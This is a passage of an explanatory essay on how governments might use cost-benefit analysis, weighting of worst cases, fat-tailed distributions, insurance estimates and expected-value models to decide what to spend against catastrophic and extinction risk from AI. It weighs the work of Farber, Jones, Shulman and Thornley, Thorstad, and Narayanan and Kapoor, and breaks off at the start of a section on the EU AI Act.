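A programme may also pay for itself without preventing any catastrophe. In a later RAND paper, the physical scientist Brian Jackson considers a future in which moderate-sized AI accidents happen fairly regularly. If the $10 billion programme prevented $1 billion of such damage a year, it would recover its cost in ten years before discounting, and any reduction in the risk of extinction would be an added benefit. An official defending the programme in court would do well to start with the smaller accidents, because there would be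 evidence of them.

### Farber's weighting of best and worst cases

Break-even analysis produces a threshold, but someone still has to decide whether the programme is likely to meet it. Farber looks for methods that work when nobody can give a probability, and finds one called α-maxmin the most practical for agencies. An official using it takes a weighted average of the worst and best plausible outcomes, with weight α on the worst.

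Farber's example has two models of what a decision will do. In one the expected harm is $1 billion, and in the other it is $10 billion, but nobody can say which model is right. Leaving aside any extra allowance for risk within each model, a weight of 0.7 on the worse one gives:

0.7 × $10 billion + 0.3 × $1 billion = $7.3 billion

The official can then compare this figure with the results for other decisions. A weight of 1 counts only the worse model, which is pure maximin, while a weight of 0.5 treats the models equally. The more pessimistic the official wants to be, the higher the weight. Farber proposes that elected or appointed officials choose it openly, so that it isn't hidden in experts' technical work.

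Unlike most versions of the precautionary principle, this method also counts what society might lose by being careful. That matters for AI because its best case is very good. Suppose a project might bring $50 trillion in benefits or do $100 trillion in damage. The project breaks even if the worst case gets a weight of one-third. A cautious official who gives it more weight than that would stop the project, while an optimist who gives it less would let the project go ahead.

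If the worst case is instead the extinction of all 8 billion people, valued at $10 million each, the loss is $80 quadrillion, and the project fails unless the weight on the worst case is below about 1 in 1,600. Even a weight of 1 in 100, which nobody would call pessimistic, is enough to stop the project. The choice of worst case therefore determines the result almost regardless of the weight. Farber asks officials to consider only outcomes plausible enough to deserve attention, so the method depends on officials judging plausibility before they do any arithmetic.

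Farber also describes robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers developed. Analysts run a policy through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, redesign it to cope with them, and repeat. They aim for a policy that does reasonably well in most futures rather than one that is ideal for the most likely future. This could work for AI-assisted attacks on a power grid, because engineers can simulate a grid, but there is no model of comparable quality for loss of control over AI.

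### Does deep uncertainty exist?

Phillips-Robins thinks agencies do not need a separate method for deep uncertainty because the concept is incoherent in practical policymaking. The argument comes from the economist Milton Friedman. People say they cannot put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still take the train to work. They would stay at home if they thought an attack at all likely, so their behaviour implies that they assign it a low probability.

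A related argument is that someone whose betting odds violate the rules of probability can end up accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Critics answer that a sensible person can refuse to bet. Phillips-Robins accepts this for bets but not for policy, because doing nothing about AI is also a choice, and society bears the consequences if that choice is wrong.

Farber starts from an experiment in which people don't seem to assign consistent probabilities. One urn contains half red balls and half blue, and another contains red and blue in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. If they avoided the second urn when betting on red because they thought less than half its balls were red, they should prefer it when betting on blue, but they avoid it in both cases.

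Economists often treat this as a mistake. Farber thinks it can be reasonable outside the laboratory, where not knowing the mixture is a sign that you don't understand the situation. There might be green balls in the urn too, or the organiser might not pay. Similarly, when two models of a danger give completely different answers, both may be wrong.

Friedman's argument proves less than Phillips-Robins needs. Officials who turn down the $10 billion programme behave as if it would cut the probability of a $10 trillion loss by less than 0.1 percentage points. That is only an upper limit, so the implied cut could be 0.09 points or zero. It also describes how the officials acted without showing that they had good grounds. The philosopher Jon Elster makes this point in an example that Phillips-Robins quotes, saying that one could get a political scientist to give a probability that Norway will be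 a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it.

Phillips-Robins replies that the remedy for poor estimates is better estimates, and that precaution is open to the same human biases. If officials apply precaution only above some level of plausibility, they again have to estimate probabilities. This is also a good objection to Farber's method, because its results depend heavily on which worst case an official chooses to include.

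Phillips-Robins and Farber disagree more about what an agency should call its numbers than about what it should do. Phillips-Robins would have the agency estimate a probability and refine it as evidence arrives, while Farber would have it choose a degree of pessimism and state that choice openly. Estimating a probability makes sense for cyberattacks, where evaluators can measure what models do. For a permanent loss of control, a probability would mostly reflect an expert's temperament, so it would be more honest to call it a degree of pessimism. Both want the agency to explain its reasoning in words. Phillips-Robins asks for a qualitative case alongside the figures, and Farber would adapt the 1986 environmental rule on missing information.

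### Fat tails and unlimited losses

Estimating a probability for every outcome does not solve the problem if the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes stay likely enough to dominate the average. Phillips-Robins illustrates this with share prices. Between 1871 and 2021, the biggest monthly rise in the main American index was about 50 percent and the biggest fall about 26 percent. If prices had followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, the biggest rise would have been around 16 percent and the biggest fall around 15 percent.

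Climate scientists face the same problem with less data. They estimated a 90 percent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 2 to 5 degrees, which leaves about a 5 percent chance of more. Warming above 6 degrees is very unlikely if the distribution is normal, but if it has a fat tail, the chance of more than 10 degrees is greater than 1 percent. The two curves look alike in the range that scientists can observe and differ at the high temperatures that would do the most harm.

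The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that a fat tail can make the expected loss unlimited. His "dismal theorem" assumes that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer people are, and that limited data leave a fat tail because people can't tell from a few observations how wide a distribution is.

A simplified example shows how the sum gets out of hand. Suppose each halving of what people have left to live on doubles the harm, so that a fall to one-half counts as 2, a fall to one-quarter as 4, and a fall to one-eighth as 8. Now compare two sets of probabilities:

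| Share of income left | Harm | Thin tail: probability | Probability × harm | Fat tail: probability | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 1 in 100 | 0.02 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.004 | 1 in 200 | 0.02 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0008 | 1 in 400 | 0.02 |

Each further step adds less to the expected harm with the thin tail, and the total never exceeds 0.025, but with the fat tail every step adds another 0.02, so the total has no limit. A society that took this literally would give up almost everything to reduce the danger slightly.

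William Nordhaus, the economist who pioneered climate-economy models, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, namely that the tail is fat enough and that the harm grows without limit as incomes approach zero. The second condition implies that people would pay almost any price to remove even a minute chance of ruin, and they plainly do not behave that way. In a passage that Farber quotes, Nordhaus still compares carbon emissions to a game of roulette with the planet and recommends paying a premium to avoid it, including for tipping points that nobody has discovered yet. Farber notes that Nordhaus admits it is difficult to work out how large the premium should be.

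Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinity, but a finite limit on the loss does not make the calculation reliable. Human extinction sets that limit, and the analyst has to decide how large a loss it is. In the example, stopping after ten halvings gives an expected harm of 0.2, and stopping after twenty gives 0.4. For AI, Posner values extinction at $600 trillion, while the usual value of a life implies $80 quadrillion. Choosing one over the other changes every result by a factor of more than 100.

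Phillips-Robins also worries about what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a minuscule chance of saving humanity outweighs a near certainty of saving thousands of people. The proposed answer is to trust a claim less the more extravagant it is. Suppose an official expects programmes of a certain kind to save no lives on average, with a standard deviation of 10 lives, and thinks that the typical error in any estimate is as large as the estimate itself. If the distributions are normal, an official told that a programme will save 10 lives should expect it to save 5. If the claim is 100 lives, the official should expect about 1, and if it is 1,000, about 0.1.

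This matches common sense about a consultant who promises miracles, but it works because the official started from a normal distribution, which makes huge effects almost impossible. Pandemics and wars follow fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme events are more likely. An official who expected the same of AI disasters would have to take the extravagant claim more seriously. The method therefore protects against invented disasters partly by assuming that real ones are very rare.

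### Obstacles in the procedure

The law professor Michael Livermore blames the mathematics less and sees the main obstacles as procedural. White House review starts when an agency proposes to do something, so a danger that no agency proposes to regulate never gets an analysis, however good the instructions in Circular A-4 are.

Evidence from Phillips-Robins fits this view. Congress explicitly required about a third of agency rules, and most of the rest are routine updates. A presidential order requires annual meetings to set priorities, but these meetings seem to have little practical effect. Writing in 2022, Phillips-Robins found no public cost-benefit assessment that tried to value regulating hostile AI, or even preventing pandemics. Political incentives help explain this, because voters rarely reward politicians for preventing disasters.

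Phillips-Robins proposes that the president order each relevant agency to submit an annual plan on catastrophic risks, with expert estimates of their probability and size, the uncertainty in those estimates, and proposals for rules or legislation. Agencies would also keep a register of such risks, and could not ignore one merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary cutoff. Such a plan is not a regulation, so an agency could write one without having to repeal anything under Executive Order 14192. The order would apply once the agency tried to turn the plan into a rule.

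The methods still matter despite Livermore's point, because an agency that put AI on its agenda would face every difficulty with weights and tails described above. But agencies could do a useful break-even analysis with the tools they already have, and none had tried by 2022, which suggests that the mathematics was not what stopped them.

### Asking insurers to price AI disasters

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose producing such estimates regularly, through an exercise modelled on one that the US Treasury runs on terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created a programme under which the government shares the largest terrorism losses with private insurers. The Treasury has collected data from these insurers every year since 2016, and taking part has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest. As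 part of the exercise, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what they would have to pay.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the exact coordinates of the crash and tells them to assume that the cloud service returns within a week. Insurers then estimate property damage, business losses and disability claims, and work out how much they and the government would each pay. Modelled losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion in total. The whole terrorism programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year to run.

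Carpenter and colleagues want the government to do the same with AI disasters. They argue that ordinary war games lack insurers' statisticians and their habit of estimating losses with their own money at stake. They also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears and expose neglected risks.

The Treasury's exercise gives the size of a loss but not its probability. Officials can still use that figure in a break-even analysis. If insurers put the damage from an AI-assisted attack on the power grid at $500 billion, a $1 billion defence programme would have to cut the probability of an attack by 0.2 percentage points to break even. Officials could then ask engineers whether the programme would do that.

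In an earlier paper, *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) go further and propose that underwriters estimate probabilities too. They think AI poses a worse problem than deep uncertainty because people cannot list everything that might go wrong. They sort disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. One team would keep writing detailed scenarios to move disasters out of the last group, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each scenario is.

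In the simplest version of their model, disasters arrive at random and each does a random amount of damage. The expected annual loss is the average number of disasters per year multiplied by the average damage per disaster. An analyst who counts only past events assigns an expected loss of zero to every new type of disaster. If the underwriters instead gave a $240 billion disaster a 1-in-200 chance each year, it would add $1.2 billion to the expected annual loss.

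Underwriters probably could not supply such a probability for AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are, and recommends a federal database of AI incidents to fill the gap. Such a database would help most with frequent, moderate accidents and least with events that have never occurred.

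Carpenter and colleagues answer that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in 2001, and that a bioweapon or a cyberattack does similar kinds of damage whether or not AI was involved. This argument is persuasive for disasters that leave a working economy behind. Insurers know what a week without cloud computing costs, and they have to pay if they get it wrong. They have no such knowledge or incentive for extinction, because nobody would be left to file or pay claims.

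## Expected-value estimates of what to spend against AI extinction risk

Economists and philosophers have tried to estimate how much a government should spend to make human extinction less likely. The best-known estimate for AI comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers, though Jones models only extinction. He assumes that companies will build advanced AI, and he counts only people alive today.

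### What removing a 1 percent risk is worth

Jones starts from the usual value of a statistical life. For someone who faces a 1 percent chance of death, removing that chance is worth:

1% × $10 million = $100,000

American output is about $85,000 per person a year, so this sum is more than a year's output. But people could pay it gradually. If the danger arrives within 20 years, they would pay $5,000 a year, or almost 6 percent of output per person. If it arrives within 10, they would pay $10,000 a year, or almost 12 percent.

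Jones compares AI risk with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of its output in the pandemic because people cut back their economic activity, and the mortality risk they faced was about 0.3 percent. He argues that similar spending could be worthwhile if AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade. He admits that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

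The comparison is also weak because Americans cut back after the virus had started killing people, and they had good reason to think that staying apart would slow it. To make AI safer, they would have to pay before anyone had died, for research that might not work. The response to Covid-19 is decent evidence that people will accept large losses to avoid a risk of this size, but it is not evidence of how much safety a government's money would buy.

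### Jones's model

To deal with that question, Jones builds a model in which a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. Extinction either happens or doesn't, once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline version. The person chooses the spending *x* that maximises:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here *u(c)* is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, *δ(x)* is the chance of extinction after spending *x*, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and *β* discounts it because it lies in the future. The person should keep spending until giving up one more dollar of consumption hurts as much as the lower risk helps. Jones rearranges this condition into a formula for *s*, the share of income to spend:

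s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years at the average American's $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones considers a plausible minimum, and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent.

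The full model needs more detailed assumptions about what money can do. In the baseline, half of the 1 percent risk will remain however much people spend. Spending a whole year's national output would remove half of the other half, and each further year's output would again halve what is left of it. Jones then varies one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Share of output to spend each year | Risk that remains |
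|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
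| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

People should sometimes spend less when spending is more effective. If spending a year's output removes 80 percent of the removable risk, they spend less than in the baseline because they reach a low level of risk sooner. They also spend less than in the baseline if it removes only 20 percent, because they get so little for their money.

Because the right values are unknown, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that could be removed from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output a year. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When he raised the upper limit on the initial risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent, and optimal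 spending was zero in only 13 percent of the runs.

### Ten years of costs

These shares are too high, apparently because the March 2025 version of the model miscounts costs. In the baseline, people give up 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years to cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. But by Jones's opening calculation, even removing the entire 1 percent risk would be worth only about 12 percent of output a year over the same ten years.

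The problem seems to be the units. The model expresses the value of a life in years of consumption, but it treats ten years of lost consumption as one. With all ten counted, the baseline assumptions imply that spending a year's output would cost $85,000 per person and remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is worth $25,000. The first dollars return more than later ones, but still only about 41 cents each, so the best amount to spend is zero. Most of the simulations would also give zero.

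Even without this correction, Jones finds that optimal spending can be zero. With his other baseline assumptions unchanged, this happens if the initial risk is 0.1 percent, if spending can remove at most a tenth of the risk, or if spending a year's output would remove only a tenth of the removable part. In each case, people gain too little safety to make up for the lost consumption.

His general conclusion could still be right, but it needs stronger assumptions than those he calls conservative. With the costs corrected, the first dollars spent break even at an initial risk of about 2.5 percent. They return about $2 each at 5 percent and about $4 at 10 percent. They would also more than break even at 1 percent if spending a year's output removed more than about 80 percent of the risk that spending can remove.

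Nobody has evidence for any of these effectiveness figures. Jones's curve also assumes that the first billion dollars does hardly any more good than the hundredth, although a field with very little money usually has a few cheap and valuable projects to fund. If that is true of AI safety, a small budget could easily pass a cost-benefit test even where a huge one fails. Jones's model also doesn't account for research that backfires. For instance, a method for controlling AI models could make companies confident enough to build more dangerous ones.

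### Counting everyone who might ever live

Adding one future generation nearly doubled Jones's baseline figure. In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted every future generation. In the scenario he calls conservative, a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, which makes 10 quadrillion lives in total.

Now suppose some project cuts the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, which is 1 in 100 million. The expected gain is:

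10 quadrillion lives ÷ 100 million = 100 million lives

At $10 million each, those lives are worth $1 quadrillion, or about 35 years of American economic output. A government that accepted this calculation would have to spend that much on a change in risk that nobody could detect.

Many people reject the premise that it is a terrible loss if future people never come to exist. On a common view, a person who is never born has not been harmed, so extinction is terrible mainly for those who die in it. Shulman and Thornley take no side on this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). They advise longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's distant future should go well, to leave Bostrom's argument out of government policy.

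Their main reason is that the argument would also justify extreme measures. A government that followed it consistently might pay scientists in risky fields large salaries to do something else, and build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. To afford this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Voters would soon remove it, so a democracy could not sustain these policies even if the philosophy behind them were correct.

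A longtermist can reply that the extreme policy does not follow. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits on what a government may force its citizens to give up. That seems right ethically, but it doesn't help a budget office much, because officials need to know how large a cut in risk justifies spending another billion dollars.

### Shulman and Thornley's own numbers

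Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the probabilities they mainly use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If these dangers are independent, the chance of at least one of them is:

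1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%

Spread evenly over the century, that risk is 1.85 percent per decade. A catastrophe of this kind would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a set of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and claim that these would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in three steps:

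1. A cut of 0.1 points in the global risk lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

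The measures therefore pass a cost-benefit test even under deliberately unfavourable assumptions. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. If the measures cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think is more realistic, the benefits are about 20 times the costs, assuming a life is worth $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 percent.

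The claim that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points has the least support. The suggestion is that, among a huge number of imagined worlds that fit the current evidence, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This explains what the number means but gives little reason to believe it.

The total is also of little use for judging AI spending, because most of the money is for defence against pandemics, including $122 billion for a national network to look for new pathogens in rivers and wastewater. Research on AI safety and governance gets at most $10 billion. On the same cautious assumptions, that part alone would break even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, which is roughly 0.15 percent of the AI risk that Ord's figure implies for the decade. This threshold is low, but still about 13 times the reduction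 that Jones's baseline curve would give for the same money.

For pandemics, they have a second argument that does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century, and economists have estimated that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. No AI disaster has happened often enough to support a calculation like this.

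Shulman and Thornley also think longtermists would lose little by settling for cost-benefit analysis. The best ways to prevent extinction are usually good ways to save people who are alive now, so a government using cost-benefit analysis would fund them anyway. Spending beyond that achieves less, partly because each measure leaves less risk for the next one to reduce. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and a 10 percent chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would cut the total by half a percentage point. If a warning system has already halved the second chance, the same laboratories would cut the total by only a quarter of a percentage point.

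They make one exception, for projects such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. These would save hardly anyone alive today, so they fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but citizens may be willing to pay something for humanity's future. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. This keeps the argument democratic, since longtermists have to persuade people to value the future before the government spends their money on it.

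### The devil's tickets

Bostrom's sum also raises doubts about expected value itself. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9 percent chance of giving ten years, which seems an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years at about 99.8 percent, and keeps going, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years of life but has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

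Every swap looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such gambles has one of three uncomfortable implications. Under a reckless theory, one should give up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain. Under a timid theory, one should sometimes turn down an improvement, however large, because it comes with a slightly lower probability. Under the third kind of theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

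Maximising expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. A theory can avoid this by setting an upper limit on value, so that beyond some point extra years or lives add almost nothing. But such a theory is timid, and is hard to reconcile with the ordinary belief that saving a second million people matters as much as saving the first.

Some philosophers accept recklessness, which they usually call fanaticism. Harris's *Summary* of one such argument describes a donor with £1,500 to give. The donor could fund mosquito nets, which would probably save a life, or a charity that wants to simulate human brains on computers so that valuable lives can continue indefinitely. The charity admits that this is probably physically impossible. A fanatic funds the simulations if the possible gain is large enough.

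*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. One alternative puts an upper limit on the total value of the world. How much a new benefit adds then depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and therefore on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. It would be very strange if a government needed to know this before deciding whether to fund AI safety.

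Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, takes the opposite view and would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Someone who always maximises expected value can be led, like the devil's customer, through a series of gambles that will very probably leave them with nothing. The blog post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces the idea of ignoring very small probabilities to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714.

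It is hard to decide which small probabilities a rule should ignore. An analyst can divide a one-in-a-million chance of disaster into a thousand one-in-a-billion chances by describing the ways it could happen in enough detail. If the cutoff lies between those two numbers, the disaster counts as a single chance but not once it is divided. More careful versions of the rule ignore only the most extreme outcomes, up to a fixed total probability. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version either is still fanatical, meaning that tiny chances of enormous stakes can decide the answer, or ranks options in a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

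Others look for a middle position. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that some of the objections defeat only crude versions of the moderate view, and that the rest apply to fanatics too. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, concludes that rational people may differ widely in how they treat extreme risks, and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite. But Tarsney thinks that in practice reason often requires the same choices as expected value, because people know very little about how much happiness and suffering exists beyond what they can affect. If everyone's welfare counts equally and can be added up, this uncertainty means that any reasonable theory will usually favour the option with the higher expected value, probably even when a donor chooses between preventing extinction and an ordinary health charity. People are free to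 depart from expected value mainly when an action reduces the risk by an extremely small amount for what it costs.

For AI policy, it matters whether a probability cutoff applies to the chance of extinction or to the change that one programme makes to that chance. If the chance of extinction is 1 percent or more, it is far above any cutoff that Monton would need, but the change from one programme may be tiny. An official who ignored every change smaller than 1 in 10,000 would reject 500 programmes that each cut the risk by 1 in 50,000, although together they would cut it by one percentage point. People wear seat belts for a similar reason, because the risk on any single trip is minute but adds up over a lifetime. This reasoning justifies cheap precautions against small risks but, as *Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out, not arbitrarily large sacrifices for one-in-a-million odds.

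### How long humanity would last anyway

Even someone who accepts expected value can question the estimate of 10 quadrillion lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that humanity has to survive 10 million centuries to produce that many. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, it has to keep the risk of extinction below about 2 in a million per century. Yet many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 percent, around 100,000 times higher.

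Suppose the risk stays at 20 percent in every century. If humanity survives this one, it can expect to last about four more. With a billion lives per century, surviving is then worth about 5 billion lives, including the current generation. Cutting this century's risk by 1 in 100 million saves 50 expected lives, compared with 100 million in Bostrom's calculation. If the risk is 1 percent per century, the same cut saves about 1,000.

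Pessimism about the future therefore weakens the argument from future generations, because people saved from one disaster would soon face others. Thorstad applies this to a proposal to spend $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes. One of the proposal's original estimates put the cost of saving a year of life at between $18 and $50. With a 20 percent risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost is between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending also lowers the risk only in the current century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Ordinary health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

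Longtermists often reply that the present is unusually dangerous. If humanity gets through the next century or two, it might learn to control its technology or settle other planets, and the risk might then stay very low. Nobody can rule this out, and even a 1-in-1,000 chance that it is true would raise the value of Bostrom's tiny cut in risk to about 100,000 lives. But the argument then depends on a small chance of an enormous future, so longtermists who make it need an answer to the devil's tickets.

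Thorstad's objection barely affects the estimates by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley, because those estimates count mainly people who are already alive. These people would lose the rest of their lives in a catastrophe this decade, no matter how dangerous the next century will be.

### Estimates of the probability

Most expert estimates of the risk from AI are far above the probabilities that philosophers argue about. The largest survey Jones cites, by Grace and colleagues, covers more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording, and the averages were above 10 percent.

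Ord got his figure by multiplying his estimates of a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a century and a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the risk before 2070 above 10 percent. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

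Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 in which specialists debated the risks with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. The two groups still disagreed after months of exchanging arguments.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (median) | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | Varies with the question | 5% or 10% |
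| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe | Before 2070 | Above 10% |
| Tournament's AI specialists (median) | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters (median) | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | 10 years | Above 10% |

The estimates differ in the outcomes and periods they cover. An existential catastrophe includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI, so an analyst who put the researchers' 5 percent into Jones's formula would count some survivors as dead. Ord's 10 percent is about 1 percent per decade if the risk is spread evenly, which makes Hubinger's estimate at least ten times higher.

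Even the superforecasters' figure, about 1 in 260, is larger than the 1-in-1,000 chance that Justice Stevens gave as an example of a significant risk. If any of these numbers is roughly right, extinction from AI is too likely to be one of the remote possibilities that Monton would ignore. However, it is unclear whether any of them is well founded enough to count as an estimate.

### Whether such numbers can guide policy

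In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters lack a sound basis for putting a probability on AI extinction. Insurers can count past car accidents, and astronomers can use earlier impacts and the physics of orbits to estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth. AI has never caused an extinction, and no theory predicts when it would, so forecasters have only their own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting estimates as guesses that look more scientific than they are because they are written as numbers.

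A forecaster's good record on other questions does not show that their estimate of extinction risk is accurate. Superforecasters earned their reputation on events such as elections, where hundreds of results show whether things they called 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time. Testing whether 0.4 percent or 3 percent is the more accurate estimate in this way would take a very large number of cases, but extinction can happen only once, so no such test is possible.

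Shulman and Thornley acknowledge part of the problem, noting that small changes in the wording of questions had an implausibly large effect on the answers in an earlier survey of AI researchers. People who work on AI may also exaggerate its power, and those who worry most may be the most willing to answer a survey about the danger.

However, unreliable forecasts can also be too low. In August 2021, forecasters predicted how well AI systems would do on four benchmarks the following June, giving ranges they thought were 90 percent likely to contain the results. Two of the four results fell outside those ranges. AI has since progressed faster than most experts expected, which is a reason to distrust confident claims that the danger is either negligible or high.

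Shulman and Thornley's reply is that the estimates do not have to be accurate, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. How far this works depends on the size of the programme. On their cautious assumptions, a $10 billion programme has to cut the risk over the decade by about 0.0015 percentage points, and a $1 trillion programme by about 0.15 points. The table shows what share of the AI risk each would have to remove:

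| Risk from AI over the decade | $10 billion programme | $1 trillion programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (superforecasters, spread evenly) | 3% | More than all of it |
| 1% (Ord, spread evenly) | 0.15% | 15% |
| 10% (Hubinger's lower limit) | 0.015% | 1.5% |

The smaller programme could pass a cost-benefit test even if the superforecasters are right, provided that the research has some effect, so the disagreement about probability hardly matters for it. The larger programme would fail on the superforecasters' figure even if it removed all of the risk, but on Hubinger's figure it would pass by removing only a small part. Jones's proposals would cost even more, since 1 percent of American output for ten years is nearly $3 trillion.

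Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk of extinction is negligible. One example is better defences against cyberattacks, since criminals already use AI to break into networks. This advice is sensible as long as such policies are available, but governments cannot use it to decide whether to accept a very expensive restriction whose main benefit is preventing extinction, such as a long halt to training larger models. As Phillips-Robins argued about deep uncertainty, a government still has to make that decision even if it declines to estimate the probability.

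An American agency would also have trouble using the surveys in court. Their median of 5 percent is well above any threshold that judges have mentioned, but the benzene ruling required substantial evidence, and a poll records opinions without the reasoning behind them. The surveys alone would not be enough for a European authority either, since the judges in the antibiotic cases wanted a scientific assessment, and a list of percentages does not show how the harm would come about.

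## The EU's rules for the most capable AI models

In the antibiotic cases, public officials had to obtain a scientific assessment before they could restrict a product. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead requires the companies that build the most capable AI models to do most of the work of assessing the danger, and to reduce it. The European Commission can fine them or take a model off the market if they do either badly.

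### Which models pose systemic risk

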